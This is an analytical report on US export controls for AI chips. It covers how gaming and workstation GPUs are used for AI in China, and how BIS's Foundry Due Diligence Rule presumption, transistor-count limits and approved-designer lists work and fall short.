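TPP can be a poor guide to how well a card does AI work. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (2023) compared machines with eight A800s, a datacenter chip that Nvidia made for China, to machines with eight RTX 4090s. The two chips have almost the same peak arithmetic speed, with the RTX 4090 slightly ahead. When adapting a trained language model to new data using LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, the A800s processed about 14,200 tokens a second and the RTX 4090s about 2,900. With a variant that compresses the model to save memory, the A800s were about three and a half times as fast. They were also much faster at running models. Differences in memory and links between chips probably explain most of the gap.

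Graphics cards do much better on small models. *Puro-2B* reports training a model entirely on a cluster of RTX 5090s, rented at $0.31 an hour per card, for less than $5,090. The cards ran at about 73 per cent of their peak arithmetic rate, which suggests that the slow links wasted little time. The paper attributes this to the model's small size.

One RTX 5090 can be enough to run a small model. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested gaming cards on a model with 8 billion parameters and prompts of about 8,000 tokens. The RTX 5090 began to answer after 0.45 seconds, while two cheaper cards of the same generation took about 5 and 10 seconds. A second card made the system only 1.14 to 1.57 times as fast, depending on the model, and its main benefit was room for longer prompts.

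ByteDance and other Chinese companies found in early tests that large numbers of linked RTX Pro 5500s can pretrain small AI models, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Pretraining is the first and most demanding stage of building a model. The companies have asked server makers to improve the card's performance, which its memory limits. The tests do not show that the cards could train the largest models, for which link speed would matter far more.

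### Nvidia's licence terms

Nvidia's main written barrier to using gaming cards in datacenters is the GeForce driver licence, which bans datacenter use except for blockchain processing, such as cryptocurrency mining. Digitec reads this as a ban on running the cards in servers for any other purpose. But the licence does not stop anyone from buying a card, rebuilding it or running a language model on it in an office. It is also a private agreement, so only Nvidia can enforce it, and breaking it does not in itself break export law.

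Nvidia does not appear to have sued any datacenter operator over the term, and users seem unworried by it. The *Puro-2B* paper names the RTX 5090 in its title and reports the rental price.

Nvidia has more effective ways to limit how its chips are used. During the cryptocurrency boom it released versions of several gaming cards that were slower at mining Ethereum, and Digitec credits them with deterring large miners for almost a year, until people found ways around the limit. For China, Nvidia slowed the AI arithmetic of the RTX 5090D but left its gaming performance largely intact. Nvidia's drivers also contained references to a lock that would stop several of these cards from working together, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks*. The ordinary RTX 5090 has no comparable barrier to running AI models.

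The blockchain exception to the ban suggests that Nvidia does not consider gaming cards physically unfit for datacenters. The ban protects a wide price gap. An H100 costs more than ten times the RTX 5090's launch price but does less than two and a half times as much arithmetic.

Nvidia itself blurs the line between workstation and datacenter cards. Its product page presents the RTX Pro 5500 as a card for rack-mounted workstations that teams can share, and lists running language models among its uses. Digital Trends' *Nvidia’s new 84GB GPU can split itself in two for AI-heavy workplaces* concluded that the card was meant for managed racks rather than deskside computers. Nvidia was also developing a server rack for 256 of the cards, but paused the project while it waited for guidance from the American and Chinese governments. BIS could reasonably treat such a rack as evidence that Nvidia had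 designed or marketed the card for datacenters, and the card would then probably fall under 3A090.a.

### How much computing power is involved

*FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives Financial Times figures for China in 2026: a supply of 3.5 million Chinese AI chips, against demand of well over 5 million. Adding a million graphics cards would bring the total supply to 4.5 million, of which the cards would make up roughly 22 per cent.

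Their share of computing power is probably lower. Huawei's best-known AI chip, the Ascend 910C, performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 12,500. Suppose that all 3.5 million Chinese chips were that powerful and that the graphics cards averaged a TPP of 4,800. The cards' share would be:

4,800 ÷ (3.5 × 12,500 + 4,800) ≈ 10 per cent

Many Chinese chips are weaker than the 910C, so the true share of the year's new computing power may be between 10 and 22 per cent. The estimate leaves out licensed H200s, smuggled datacenter chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, all of which would lower the share.

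The RTX Pro 5500 could raise it. An H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16, or about 15,800, so a card with a TPP just under 4,800 does at most 30 per cent as much arithmetic. At that ratio, the 700,000 cards in Bloomberg's report would equal about 210,000 H100s, and the 6 million in The Information's report would equal about 1.8 million.

### Whether the gap matters

There is a good case that using gaming and workstation cards for AI matters little. The cards are badly suited to training the largest models and expensive for the computing power they provide. At $11,000, an RTX Pro 5500 offers at most 27 billion operations a second per dollar, while an H100 offers 33 to 40 billion. An RTX 5090 does about half as much arithmetic per watt as an H100. Nvidia expects to devote much of its manufacturing capacity from 2027 to its next datacenter chips, and Beijing may not let companies buy the cards in bulk.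 Nvidia argues that the US limits are outdated and that Chinese makers of workstation chips have grown rapidly since 2022. If so, stricter limits on graphics cards might mostly help those competitors.

But poor value does not deter buyers who have no better option. Chinese companies cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and they have ordered millions of RTX Pro 5500s at this price. They want them mainly to run models, which benefits from the card's 84 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than an H100 has. Nvidia and Beijing limit the supply, not BIS. If Nvidia made more of the cards and Beijing approved their purchase, the datacenter designation would not stop the sales as long as the cards count as workstation products.

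So the gap probably does little to help Chinese companies train the largest models, but it could add substantially to their computing power for running models and training small ones. How serious that is depends on what the controls are for. BIS has cited military uses such as unmanned combat systems, and many of those need little computing power. A laboratory could download a trained model and adapt it on a few cards, or train a small network to recognise vehicles in drone footage.

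C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group in Washington, found in purchase records that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The real number is almost certainly higher, because C4ADS counted only chips that the records named. It also counted only restricted chips, so the total excludes RTX 4090Ds, which the institutes could order legally.

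## The presumption that foundries and packagers must overcome

The foundry that makes Nvidia's processors has less freedom than Nvidia to classify them. Foundries and packagers must treat every advanced logic chip they ship as a datacenter chip in the top tier, 3A090.a, unless they hold one of three kinds of evidence that it is something else. BIS set out this presumption in Note 1 to 3A090.a, as part of the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, and gave companies until 31 January 2025 to comply.

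### Why BIS stopped relying on customers' word

A foundry may know little about what the finished product will do, and until 2025 it relied heavily on its customer's description. In October 2023 BIS gave foundries a warning sign, Red Flag 19, to help them spot false descriptions. It applied to any order for a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. A foundry that received such an order had to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. If the answers did not resolve its doubts, it had to ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

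BIS later concluded that a chip can reach the limits of 3A090 with fewer than 50 billion transistors. Nvidia's AD104 die, for example, has 35.8 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory, yet the L4 server card built on it falls under 3A090.a. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and hire a separate packager to combine them. Foundries had difficulty classifying their own products, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

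One such case came to light in October 2024. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC, the world's largest foundry, inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, a datacenter AI processor. US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei.

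In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers certain AI chips made on its 7-nanometre and newer processes. In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive goods under US control. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. It also reported an estimate by Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, that TSMC had made nearly three million chips to Sophgo's design and that they probably reached Huawei.

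The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not name Sophgo in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, but it wrote that the risk of designers misstating their chips' performance "is not hypothetical". BIS had seen buyers in China and elsewhere use intermediaries and shell companies to get around the controls. It therefore chose two facts that a manufacturer could check without trusting the customer. A foundry always knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can work out with the packager how many transistors are in the finished package.

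### Which companies and chips the presumption covers

In the chain from a designer in California to a datacenter in Singapore, the presumption binds the foundry in Taiwan when it ships dies to Malaysia, and the packager in Malaysia when it ships finished chips to the server maker. It does not bind the designer, the server maker or the reseller, who classify their goods in the ordinary way. BIS also excluded items that fall under the entries for computers and servers from the presumption. BIS expected the presumption to matter mainly when a foundry ships chips to a designer or a packager.

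The presumption covers logic chips, which process data, but not memory chips, which store it. A logic chip is covered if it was made at "the 16/14 nanometer node" or below, or if it has non-planar transistors. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. The number in its name no longer measures any one part of the chip, so BIS refers companies to a 2016 industry roadmap to determine which processes count. In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel with a switch, called the gate, on top. In a non-planar transistor, the channel stands up like a fin or passes through the gate, which gives the gate better control over the current. Most foundries adopted fins at about the 16/14-nanometre generation, so the two conditions mostly cover the same chips.

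These conditions cover the processors in most recent phones and laptops, as well as many chips for cars, network equipment and cryptocurrency mining. BIS acknowledged that its broad licence requirement could capture a "substantial number of low-risk transactions", and it intended the three ways of overcoming the presumption to free those transactions from it.

The foundry must presume both that the chip is specified in 3A090.a and that its designer designed or marketed it for datacenters. BIS needed the second part because a chip meant for gamers with a TPP below 4,800 would otherwise fall outside 3A090.a. While the presumption stands, the foundry must meet every licence requirement that applies to 3A090.a. Once a phone maker has received the chip, the presumption no longer applies to the phone maker's own sales, so the chip does not permanently become a datacenter chip in law.

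The effect of the presumption depends on where a licence is required. BIS wrote Note 1 to work with the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which it never enforced. A foundry in Taiwan could therefore generally ship a presumed datacenter chip to a packager in Malaysia without a licence, unless it was shipping for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The presumption still applied to the chip, but often had little practical effect until November 2026.

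Foundries also need a lawful way to ship chips that really are in 3A090.a, such as the processor of an Nvidia H100. License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) allows shipments to private companies outside D:5 and Macau for development, production or storage, if the recipient's headquarters and ultimate parent are also outside those places. For 3A090.a chips, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule limited the exception to those from approved or authorized designers, so a designer's status matters even when the chip's classification is undisputed.

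### A data sheet from a vetted designer

The simplest way to overcome the presumption is to get a data sheet, or another signed-off statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, from an approved or authorized designer. The figures must indicate that the chip is not specified in 3A090.a. The US government has vetted approved designers and listed them by name. An authorized designer is an unlisted company from Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5 that agrees to let the foundry report on it to BIS.

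The designer's approved status is not enough, because the statement must also place the chip outside 3A090.a. A foundry making H100 processors cannot overcome the presumption this way because, although Nvidia is an approved designer, its data sheet shows that the chip exceeds the limits.

Chips in the middle range are harder cases. The performance figures of the RTX 4070 Ti's processor would put it in 3A090.a, and it is excluded only because it is a gaming chip. Under Note 1, the designer must supply the two performance figures, but the note does not specify what the designer must supply about the chip's purpose. The foundry presumably relies on the designer's statement that the chip is outside the entry, so the designer still answers the question of design and marketing at this stage.

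If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, foundries and packagers cannot use its data sheet to overcome the presumption. In paragraph d of Note 1, BIS forbids them to rely on a statement from the end user or anyone else in the transaction, except in the three permitted ways.

### Counting transistors

The other two ways depend on the number of transistors in the finished package. A foundry can overcome the presumption if it packages the die itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the count is below a set limit. If another company does the packaging, that company can give the same attestation, but only if it is on BIS's list of approved packagers. In both cases the company that attests has handled the finished package and does not depend on the customer's description.

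BIS set one limit of 30 billion transistors for all packages and higher limits, which start later, for packages without high-bandwidth memory:

| Shipment completed in | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | No higher limit given |
| 2029 or later | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

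The text that BIS published in January 2025 leaves a gap for 2028, both in its explanation of the rule and in Note 1. Read literally, the limit for packages without HBM rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027, falls to 30 billion in 2028 and rises to 40 billion in 2029. BIS probably did not intend this, since it gave no reason for a one-year reduction. But nothing in the note would support a packager that relied on the 35 billion limit in 2028.

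Paragraph d contains a second drafting error. In its explanation, BIS described a presumption for packages "exceeding" the transistor limit, but in the note itself it wrote "is below". Read literally, the paragraph requires foundries to presume that small chips are datacenter chips. The rest of the note makes the intended meaning clear.

The company does not have to count actual transistors. It can multiply the area of the die by the transistor density of the manufacturing process, meaning the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre:

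approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

If a process can fit 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a 290-square-millimetre die has an approximated transistor count of 29 billion. A package with this as its only advanced logic die passes. If a packager puts two of these dies in one package, their counts add up to 58 billion and the package fails, though each die is unchanged.

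The limits lead to these results at the same assumed density:

| Logic dies in one package | Count | 2026 | 2027, without HBM | 2029, without HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 290 mm² | 29 billion | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| One of 340 mm² | 34 billion | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| One of 380 mm² | 38 billion | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Two of 290 mm² | 58 billion | Fails | Fails | Fails |

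Only advanced logic dies count towards the total. Adding a die made on an older, planar process, for example to handle connections to other parts of a computer, does not raise the count. Memory dies do not count either, although a chip with HBM does not qualify for the higher limits.

The multiplication usually overestimates the transistor count, because no real design fills the whole die at the greatest possible density. BIS accepted this because a die that passes on an overestimate would also pass on an exact count. For close cases, it also allowed the foundry or packager to estimate the count by running standard design-checking software on the GDS file, which describes the shapes on each layer of the chip.

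The choice of method can decide whether a die passes. For example, suppose an unlisted designer ordered a die identical to Nvidia's AD104, which has an area of about 294 square millimetres. Published estimates put the peak density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process at about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, so the simple method gives 40.6 billion transistors, just over the limit for 2029. An estimate from the customer's design file should come out near Nvidia's own figure of 35.8 billion, and the die would pass, even though the L4 built on AD104 is a 3A090.a product. But BIS had itself noted that contracts may forbid foundries to analyse the design file.

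The limit of 30 billion transistors would have mattered in a case like Sophgo's. Huawei listed the main die of the original Ascend 910, from 2019, at 456 square millimetres. At the 91 million transistors per square millimetre usually quoted for TSMC's basic 7-nanometre process, a die of that size would count as having about 41 billion. That is below the 50 billion of the old warning sign but well above 30 billion. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been an approved or authorized designer, so its own data sheet would not have helped, and TSMC would have had to presume that the die was a datacenter chip.

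### The lists, the reports and the customer form

BIS published its first list of approved designers with the rule, and most of the 33 names on it are American. Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm are on it, and so are companies that few people think of as chip designers, such as Boeing and Block, a payments company that also designs chips for mining bitcoin. The foreign companies include Germany's Infineon, Taiwan's MediaTek and Japan's Sony. The list of approved packagers has 24 names, including TSMC, Samsung and Amkor. Intel and IBM are on both lists.

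To compile the packagers' list, BIS looked for companies that already packaged advanced logic chips and had headquarters outside Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS and other agencies then examined each company, using public sources and other information available to the government. For both lists, they considered factors such as a company's record on export controls, ownership and ability to prevent diversion.

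Other companies can apply to join either list. An applicant must describe its ownership, its ties to governments and armed forces, and the advanced chips it expects to design or package, including their performance and intended uses. It must also agree to inspections by US officials. The End-User Review Committee, made up of several US agencies, decides on applications. It will not consider companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reasoned that such companies could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. A rejected company faces no new licence requirement and may apply again. BIS can also suspend or remove approved companies.

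Authorized designers do not go through this examination before they start ordering, so BIS requires reports about them. Every three months, the foundry must tell BIS the designer's name, address and contact person, the names of the products it made that fall under 3A090.a or that it must presume do, and how many it sold to the designer. The quarters end in January, April, July and October, and each report is due about a month later. The foundry need not report on a designer once the designer joins the approved list.

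With the report, the foundry sends a form of 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. Some are simple checks for a shell company, such as whether the designer lacks a website, whether its email addresses use its own domain, and whether its telephone code matches its address. Others concern ownership, such as whether any company in the group has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Others cover the order, including whether its size fits the company, whether the customer is paying more than the market price, and whether the final destination is a freight forwarder, a company that arranges shipping for others. The foundry must explain how it resolved each "yes". An unresolved "yes" is a red flag that the foundry must investigate further before continuing with the sale.

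BIS expected these arrangements to let most business continue without licences. Customers in Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries supplied the vast majority of the foundries' revenue, and BIS estimated that the rule would add only 375 licence applications a year. BIS invited comments until March 2025, and SIA (2025), the US semiconductor industry's trade association, responded.

### The extension to the end of 2026

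BIS intended authorized status to be temporary. Under the original note, any designer that met the conditions was authorized until 13 April 2026. After that date, a designer would also have to apply for the approved list, and its authorized status would end 180 days after it applied.

A few days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications. BIS estimated that the extension would bring in 75 more requests for advisory opinions, which is how companies apply, and add 20 approved designers to the original 33.

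The 180-day limit remains, and it could disadvantage companies that applied early. Under the note, the 180 days run from the date of the application. A German designer that applied on 1 December 2026 would stay authorized until 30 May 2027. One that applied in May 2026 and had received no answer by the end of the year would lose its status at once, because its 180 days would already have passed. However, BIS wrote in its explanation of the extension that applicants may count as authorized for 180 days after 31 December, which would give both companies until the end of June. The note would normally prevail over the explanation, so an early applicant has good reason to ask BIS which date it will use.

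A designer that has neither applied for nor received approval can still have its chips made. But its data sheets will no longer overcome the presumption, so the foundry will have to rely on the transistor count or obtain a licence.

### The changes of November 2026

The Remote Access Rule removed the transistor count as a way to overcome the presumption for designers in many countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an attestation from the foundry or the approved packager can no longer overcome the presumption if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in one of the five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where the rule added a licence requirement. The designer must generally be approved or authorized instead.

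Foundries must check the designer's location and its parent's location separately. A designer in Malaysia with a German parent cannot rely on the transistor count, and neither can a designer in Germany with a Malaysian parent. The designer in Germany could still qualify as an authorized designer, since it is headquartered there and its parent is outside Macau and D:5.

BIS also now requires a foundry or packager to get a licence to ship an advanced logic chip in 3A090.a to any destination, including Germany or Japan, if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. This restores much of the reach that the presumption lost when BIS decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A chip that the foundry cannot clear needs a licence even to go from Taiwan to a packager elsewhere.

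The position of a designer now depends on its country, as these examples show:

| Designer | Can its data sheet overcome the presumption? | Can a transistor count overcome it? |
|---|---|---|
| On the approved list, with headquarters in the United States | Yes | Yes |
| Unlisted, in Germany, South Korea or Taiwan | Yes, while it is authorized | Yes |
| Unlisted, in Chile | No | Yes |
| Unlisted, in Malaysia, Singapore or Saudi Arabia | No | No |
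| Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent | No, and it cannot join the list | No |

Designers headquartered outside Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries cannot become authorized, so they need approved status to avoid the new licence requirement for 3A090.a chips. Holland & Knight single out Israel, which has many chip designers, and expect immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

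The change is greatest for Chinese designers. In May 2025 the phone maker Xiaomi announced its own processor, the XRING O1, made on a 3-nanometre process with 19 billion transistors. Until November 2026 a foundry or approved packager could have cleared such a chip with a transistor count. Now the foundry cannot overcome the presumption, because a Chinese designer cannot be approved or authorized. It must treat the phone chip as a datacenter chip and apply for a licence.

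The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still grant the licence, and it wanted to see such orders before foundries filled them. It explained that the change gives the government "critical oversight" over companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the change as closing one of three routes by which Chinese companies obtained computing power they could not buy directly, in which they designed their own chips and had a foreign foundry make them.

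Foundries and packagers outside the United States may lose business as a result. Samsung runs a foundry business, and at least six of the 24 packagers on the original list are Korean. 이 reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) that chip companies in South Korea had used the approved packagers' attestations as a fast track for orders from designers in third countries. The article attributes the change to Chinese companies obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in such countries. Until BIS approves it, a genuine designer in Singapore now faces the same restriction as a shell company there.

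## What overcoming the presumption proves

BIS based the datacenter presumption on facts that a manufacturer can check, but none of them is the fact at issue, which is whether somebody designed or marketed the chip for datacenters. The reasoning in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule comes to this:

1. A foundry or packager can observe a chip's manufacturing process and its number of transistors without trusting the customer.
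2. The number of transistors predicts whether the chip reaches the performance limits of 3A090.a.
3. A chip that reaches those limits is a datacenter chip.
4. Companies that the US government has vetted, or that are based in trusted countries, report truthfully.
5. Therefore a foundry can safely ship a chip that has few transistors or a trusted designer's data sheet, and should treat any other advanced logic chip as a datacenter chip.

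### What a manufacturer can see

A foundry knows which process it used and how large a die it made, but it does not observe the transistor count as directly. Multiplying the die's area by the process's density gives the count for a die packed as densely as the process allows. The customer's design may be less dense, so a die like Nvidia's AD104 can fail on that estimate and pass on a count from the design file.

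BIS accepted this error because it expected the result to be too high and never too low. Whether that holds depends on which density figure the foundry uses. The figures usually quoted are for logic circuits, but a processor's cache memory is packed more tightly. In TSMC's 5-nanometre process, a six-transistor memory cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres. That is about 286 million transistors per square millimetre before allowing for supporting circuits, compared with the 138 million usually quoted for the process. A die that is mostly cache could therefore hold more transistors than the usual figure predicts. BIS did not specify which figure to use.

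The count can also be required before the package exists. In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) pointed out that a foundry working for an unlisted designer needs the approved packager's attestation before it ships the dies to that packager, so the packager can attest only to what it plans to build. The association asked BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved packagers. This change would probably improve the evidence, because the packager would still have to overcome the presumption when it shipped the finished chip, and by then it could examine the package.

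BIS also lets companies that only test chips apply to join the packagers' list. The association objected that a tester cannot confirm a transistor count, because only the company that assembles the package knows what is in it.

The association also asked BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors from the count. These do no computing, and designers add them so that etching and polishing affect the whole die evenly. They don't affect the multiplication, which uses only area, but they could matter in close cases, where BIS allows an estimate from the design file of "both active and passive" transistors. If "passive" includes dummies, a chip could fail because of them.

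### From transistors to performance

Chips with similar transistor counts can differ widely in performance. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800. The die in the RTX 4090 has 76 billion, and the card's TPP is about 5,300. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion and a TPP below 1,600, because most of its transistors are used for other work, such as running ordinary programs and storing data.

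The H100 gets about 200 units of TPP from each billion transistors. At that rate a chip would need only 8 billion to reach a TPP of 1,600 and 24 billion to reach 4,800:

1,600 ÷ 200 = 8 billion

4,800 ÷ 200 = 24 billion

Such a chip would also exceed the performance density limit of 5.92, since the H100's density is about 19. So a chip built purely for AI could have well under 30 billion transistors and still fall under 3A090.a.

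Google has made such a chip, the TPU v4, which it uses to train models in its own datacenters. The TPU v4 has 22 billion transistors and performs 275 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 4,400. Its die is smaller than 600 square millimetres, so its performance density is at least 7.3. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an approved designer and can clear or declare its chips with a data sheet. The table instead considers an unlisted designer in Chile, where the transistor count is still available, ordering the same designs as several well-known companies. It assumes that the foundry counts the transistors from the design file.

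| Design | Main use | Transistors (billions) | TPP | Does the count clear it in 2026? | Does it reach the 3A090.a limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 | Datacenter AI | 22 | 4,400 | Yes | Yes |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | Phones | 29 | Under 1,600 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia GB205 (in the RTX 5070) | Gaming | 31 | 1,900 | No | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | Datacenter AI | 80 | 15,800 | No | Yes |
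| Apple M3 Max | Laptops | 92 | Under 1,600 | No | No |

The transistor count wrongly clears the TPU v4, and it would wrongly fail the M3 Max even under the highest limit, which applies in 2029. The phone chip passes with less than a billion transistors to spare, so a slightly larger successor would fail in 2026.

BIS wrote only that a packaged chip below the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That is a claim about which chips people order, and it is probably right about most orders, since phone and laptop processors far outnumber AI chips. It is much less reassuring about a customer who knows the limit and wants to get under it. Nvidia has repeatedly designed cards to fall just below a published threshold, and BIS abandoned its old warning sign of 50 billion transistors partly because a customer could order a die just short of it.

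According to 이, BIS wanted in November 2026 to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make AI chips that they had split up to stay below the limit. Transistors are added up across dies in the same package, so the buyer has to keep the dies in separate packages and connect them on a circuit board, where links are slower. The slower links matter most when training large models. For running smaller models, many modest chips can be good enough, as Chinese companies' orders for graphics cards suggest.

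BIS responded to this risk by no longer letting designers in countries it distrusts use the transistor count to overcome the presumption, but it did not change the limits. A front company in Chile could still try the same method. Passing would not make its chip legal, since overcoming the presumption does not change what the chip is. BIS now requires a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip from an unlisted designer to any country, whatever the chip's transistor count. But a foundry with a passing count has little reason to suspect that it needs a licence.

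BIS has a more direct method for some finished chips. Its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, which opened the way for licences to send H200-class chips to China, made independent testing in the United States a condition. Such testing requires a finished chip, so it can't be done on a bare die on its way to a packager. The packager could run the chip once it is finished, but usually does so with the designer's test programs, which check for defects and need not reveal the chip's full speed.

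### Chips that fail without being powerful

In *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, Barath Harithas and Fang-Wei Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, warned that the foundry due diligence rule would catch more than the industry had expected. They noted that a chip below the performance limits could still be refused export if the foundry could not get a reliable attestation. They also said BIS had lowered the scope of control from 50 billion transistors to between 30 and 40 billion. BIS did not change the performance limits of 3A090, but the effect is similar for a designer without a trusted data sheet.

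Since November 2026, some chips have failed to overcome the presumption even with very few transistors. A bitcoin-mining chip calculates one function, SHA-256, using additions and bitwise operations. It performs no multiply-accumulate operations, so its TPP is zero. Bitdeer, a mining company in Singapore, designs such chips. Unless BIS has approved Bitdeer, a foundry cannot use the company's data sheet or a transistor count, and it must presume that the mining chip belongs in the same tier as an H100.

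In 2025, the association asked BIS to exempt any chip with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that such chips were unlikely to be used to train AI. A chip with 10 billion transistors could have a TPP of 2,000 if it matched the H100's TPP per transistor, so the exemption would not be perfectly safe. The association offered to exclude chips with high-bandwidth memory or an equivalent, such as fast connections between dies, which would remove most of the chips attractive for AI training. At the time, the exemption would mainly have saved paperwork, because almost any unlisted designer could already clear such a chip with a transistor count. It would do much more now for designers in Singapore or Malaysia, who have no other way to clear a chip without BIS's approval.

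It also asked for relief for prototypes. Foundries often put designs from several customers on one "multi-project wafer" so the customers can share the cost of a trial run, which typically yields a few hundred dies of each design. If BIS still wanted some control, the association suggested an exception from the approved-packager requirement for up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each run. Even if all 600 dies were as powerful as a TPU v4, their combined TPP would be 2.64 million, equal to about 170 H100s. That is enough to be useful to a laboratory but far less than a large AI datacenter has. Because a customer could book many runs, BIS would also need an annual cap.

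The association made a simpler request about the wafers a foundry makes to check its own process. The foundry may send them to a packager and take them back, and no customer receives them. Note 1 makes no exception for them. Law firms' lists of the main changes in the November 2026 rule include none of the exemptions.

### Designers in Israel

The consequences for Israeli designers depend on how powerful their chips are. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for advanced chips that do belong in 3A090.a. The foundry now needs a licence for these chips unless BIS has approved the designer.

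It is less clear whether Israeli designers can still use a transistor count for ordinary chips. Israel is in both group D:4 and group A:6. National Law Review says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew the transistor count from designers in D:4, and it mentions no exception. But BIS summarised the change as affecting designers in destinations that "face a license requirement" for advanced chips, and A:6 countries have usually been exempt from that requirement. On this narrower reading, an Israeli designer can still use a transistor count, while on the broader one it is in the same position as a designer in Singapore.

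Mobileye, a company in Jerusalem, designs chips for driver assistance. It advertises 34 trillion 8-bit operations a second for its EyeQ6 High, which gives a TPP of about 270, roughly a sixth of the lowest limit in 3A090. If BIS has not approved Mobileye and the broader reading is right, a foundry must presume that this car chip is a datacenter chip. Intel, an approved designer, owned most of Mobileye when BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, but BIS did not say whether a subsidiary shares its parent's approval. The association asked BIS to extend approval to wholly owned subsidiaries of American companies wherever they are. That might not have helped Mobileye, which has other shareholders.

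### From performance to purpose

3A090.a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its purpose, though a seller can use License Exceptions NAC and ACA only if the chip is neither designed nor marketed for datacenters. In the band below, where the GB205 falls, 3A090.a covers a chip only if it was designed or marketed for datacenters. Suppose the designer in Chile wants to sell a chip like the GB205 for gaming. The designer could show the foundry the display outputs in the circuit, its advertisements and its contracts with makers of gaming cards. None of this would overcome the presumption, because none of it is a trusted designer's data sheet or a transistor count.

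A transistor count doesn't show what market a chip was designed or marketed for, or how it is used. If the count correctly indicates that the chip is too weak to fall under 3A090.a, the chip's purpose doesn't matter. With a data sheet, the foundry relies on the designer to identify the purpose, as in ordinary classification. Neither method gives the foundry independent evidence of what the chip is for.

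BIS asks foundries about use only in the customer form for authorized designers. One question is whether the designer's stated end use is "inconsistent with the nature of their business". A games company ordering a games chip would pass. A cloud company's supplier would also pass if it had sold games chips before and described its order as a games chip.

BIS can defend the premise by pointing out that a presumption assigns the burden of proof and need not be true of every chip. If a foundry wrongly presumes that a gaming chip is a datacenter chip, it applies for a licence, and BIS can then consider evidence of the intended market. The error causes delay and expense for the small share of business from outside the trusted countries, while the opposite error may let a military laboratory obtain chips.

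This defence is reasonable up to a point, and the use of gaming cards in Chinese AI servers strengthens it, because it suggests that a chip's performance may matter more than its label. But BIS does not apply that view consistently. It lets Nvidia sell the RTX 4070 Ti without a 3A090 licence because the card is for gaming, while giving an unlisted designer of an identical chip no way to make the same case to its foundry. The chips and buyers could be the same in both cases, so the difference is how far BIS trusts each company.

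### How far the trusted companies can be trusted

BIS claimed only that designers with a strong record of compliance and government vetting are "likely to be trustworthy", and that companies in the trusted countries are generally less likely to misstate what their chips can do. It reasoned that these countries belong to export control agreements, can control sensitive goods themselves or have other incentives to comply. A company could still issue a false data sheet, but a large one on the approved list has a great deal to lose, and BIS can remove it.

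BIS's checks are in some respects weaker than the word "approved" suggests. BIS chose the original designers and packagers without requiring the applications in which later candidates must agree to inspections, and it promised only "supplemental outreach" to them. It also set no condition on where approved packagers do the packaging. A foundry that packages its own dies must do so outside Macau and the D:5 countries, but an approved packager might use its plant in China.

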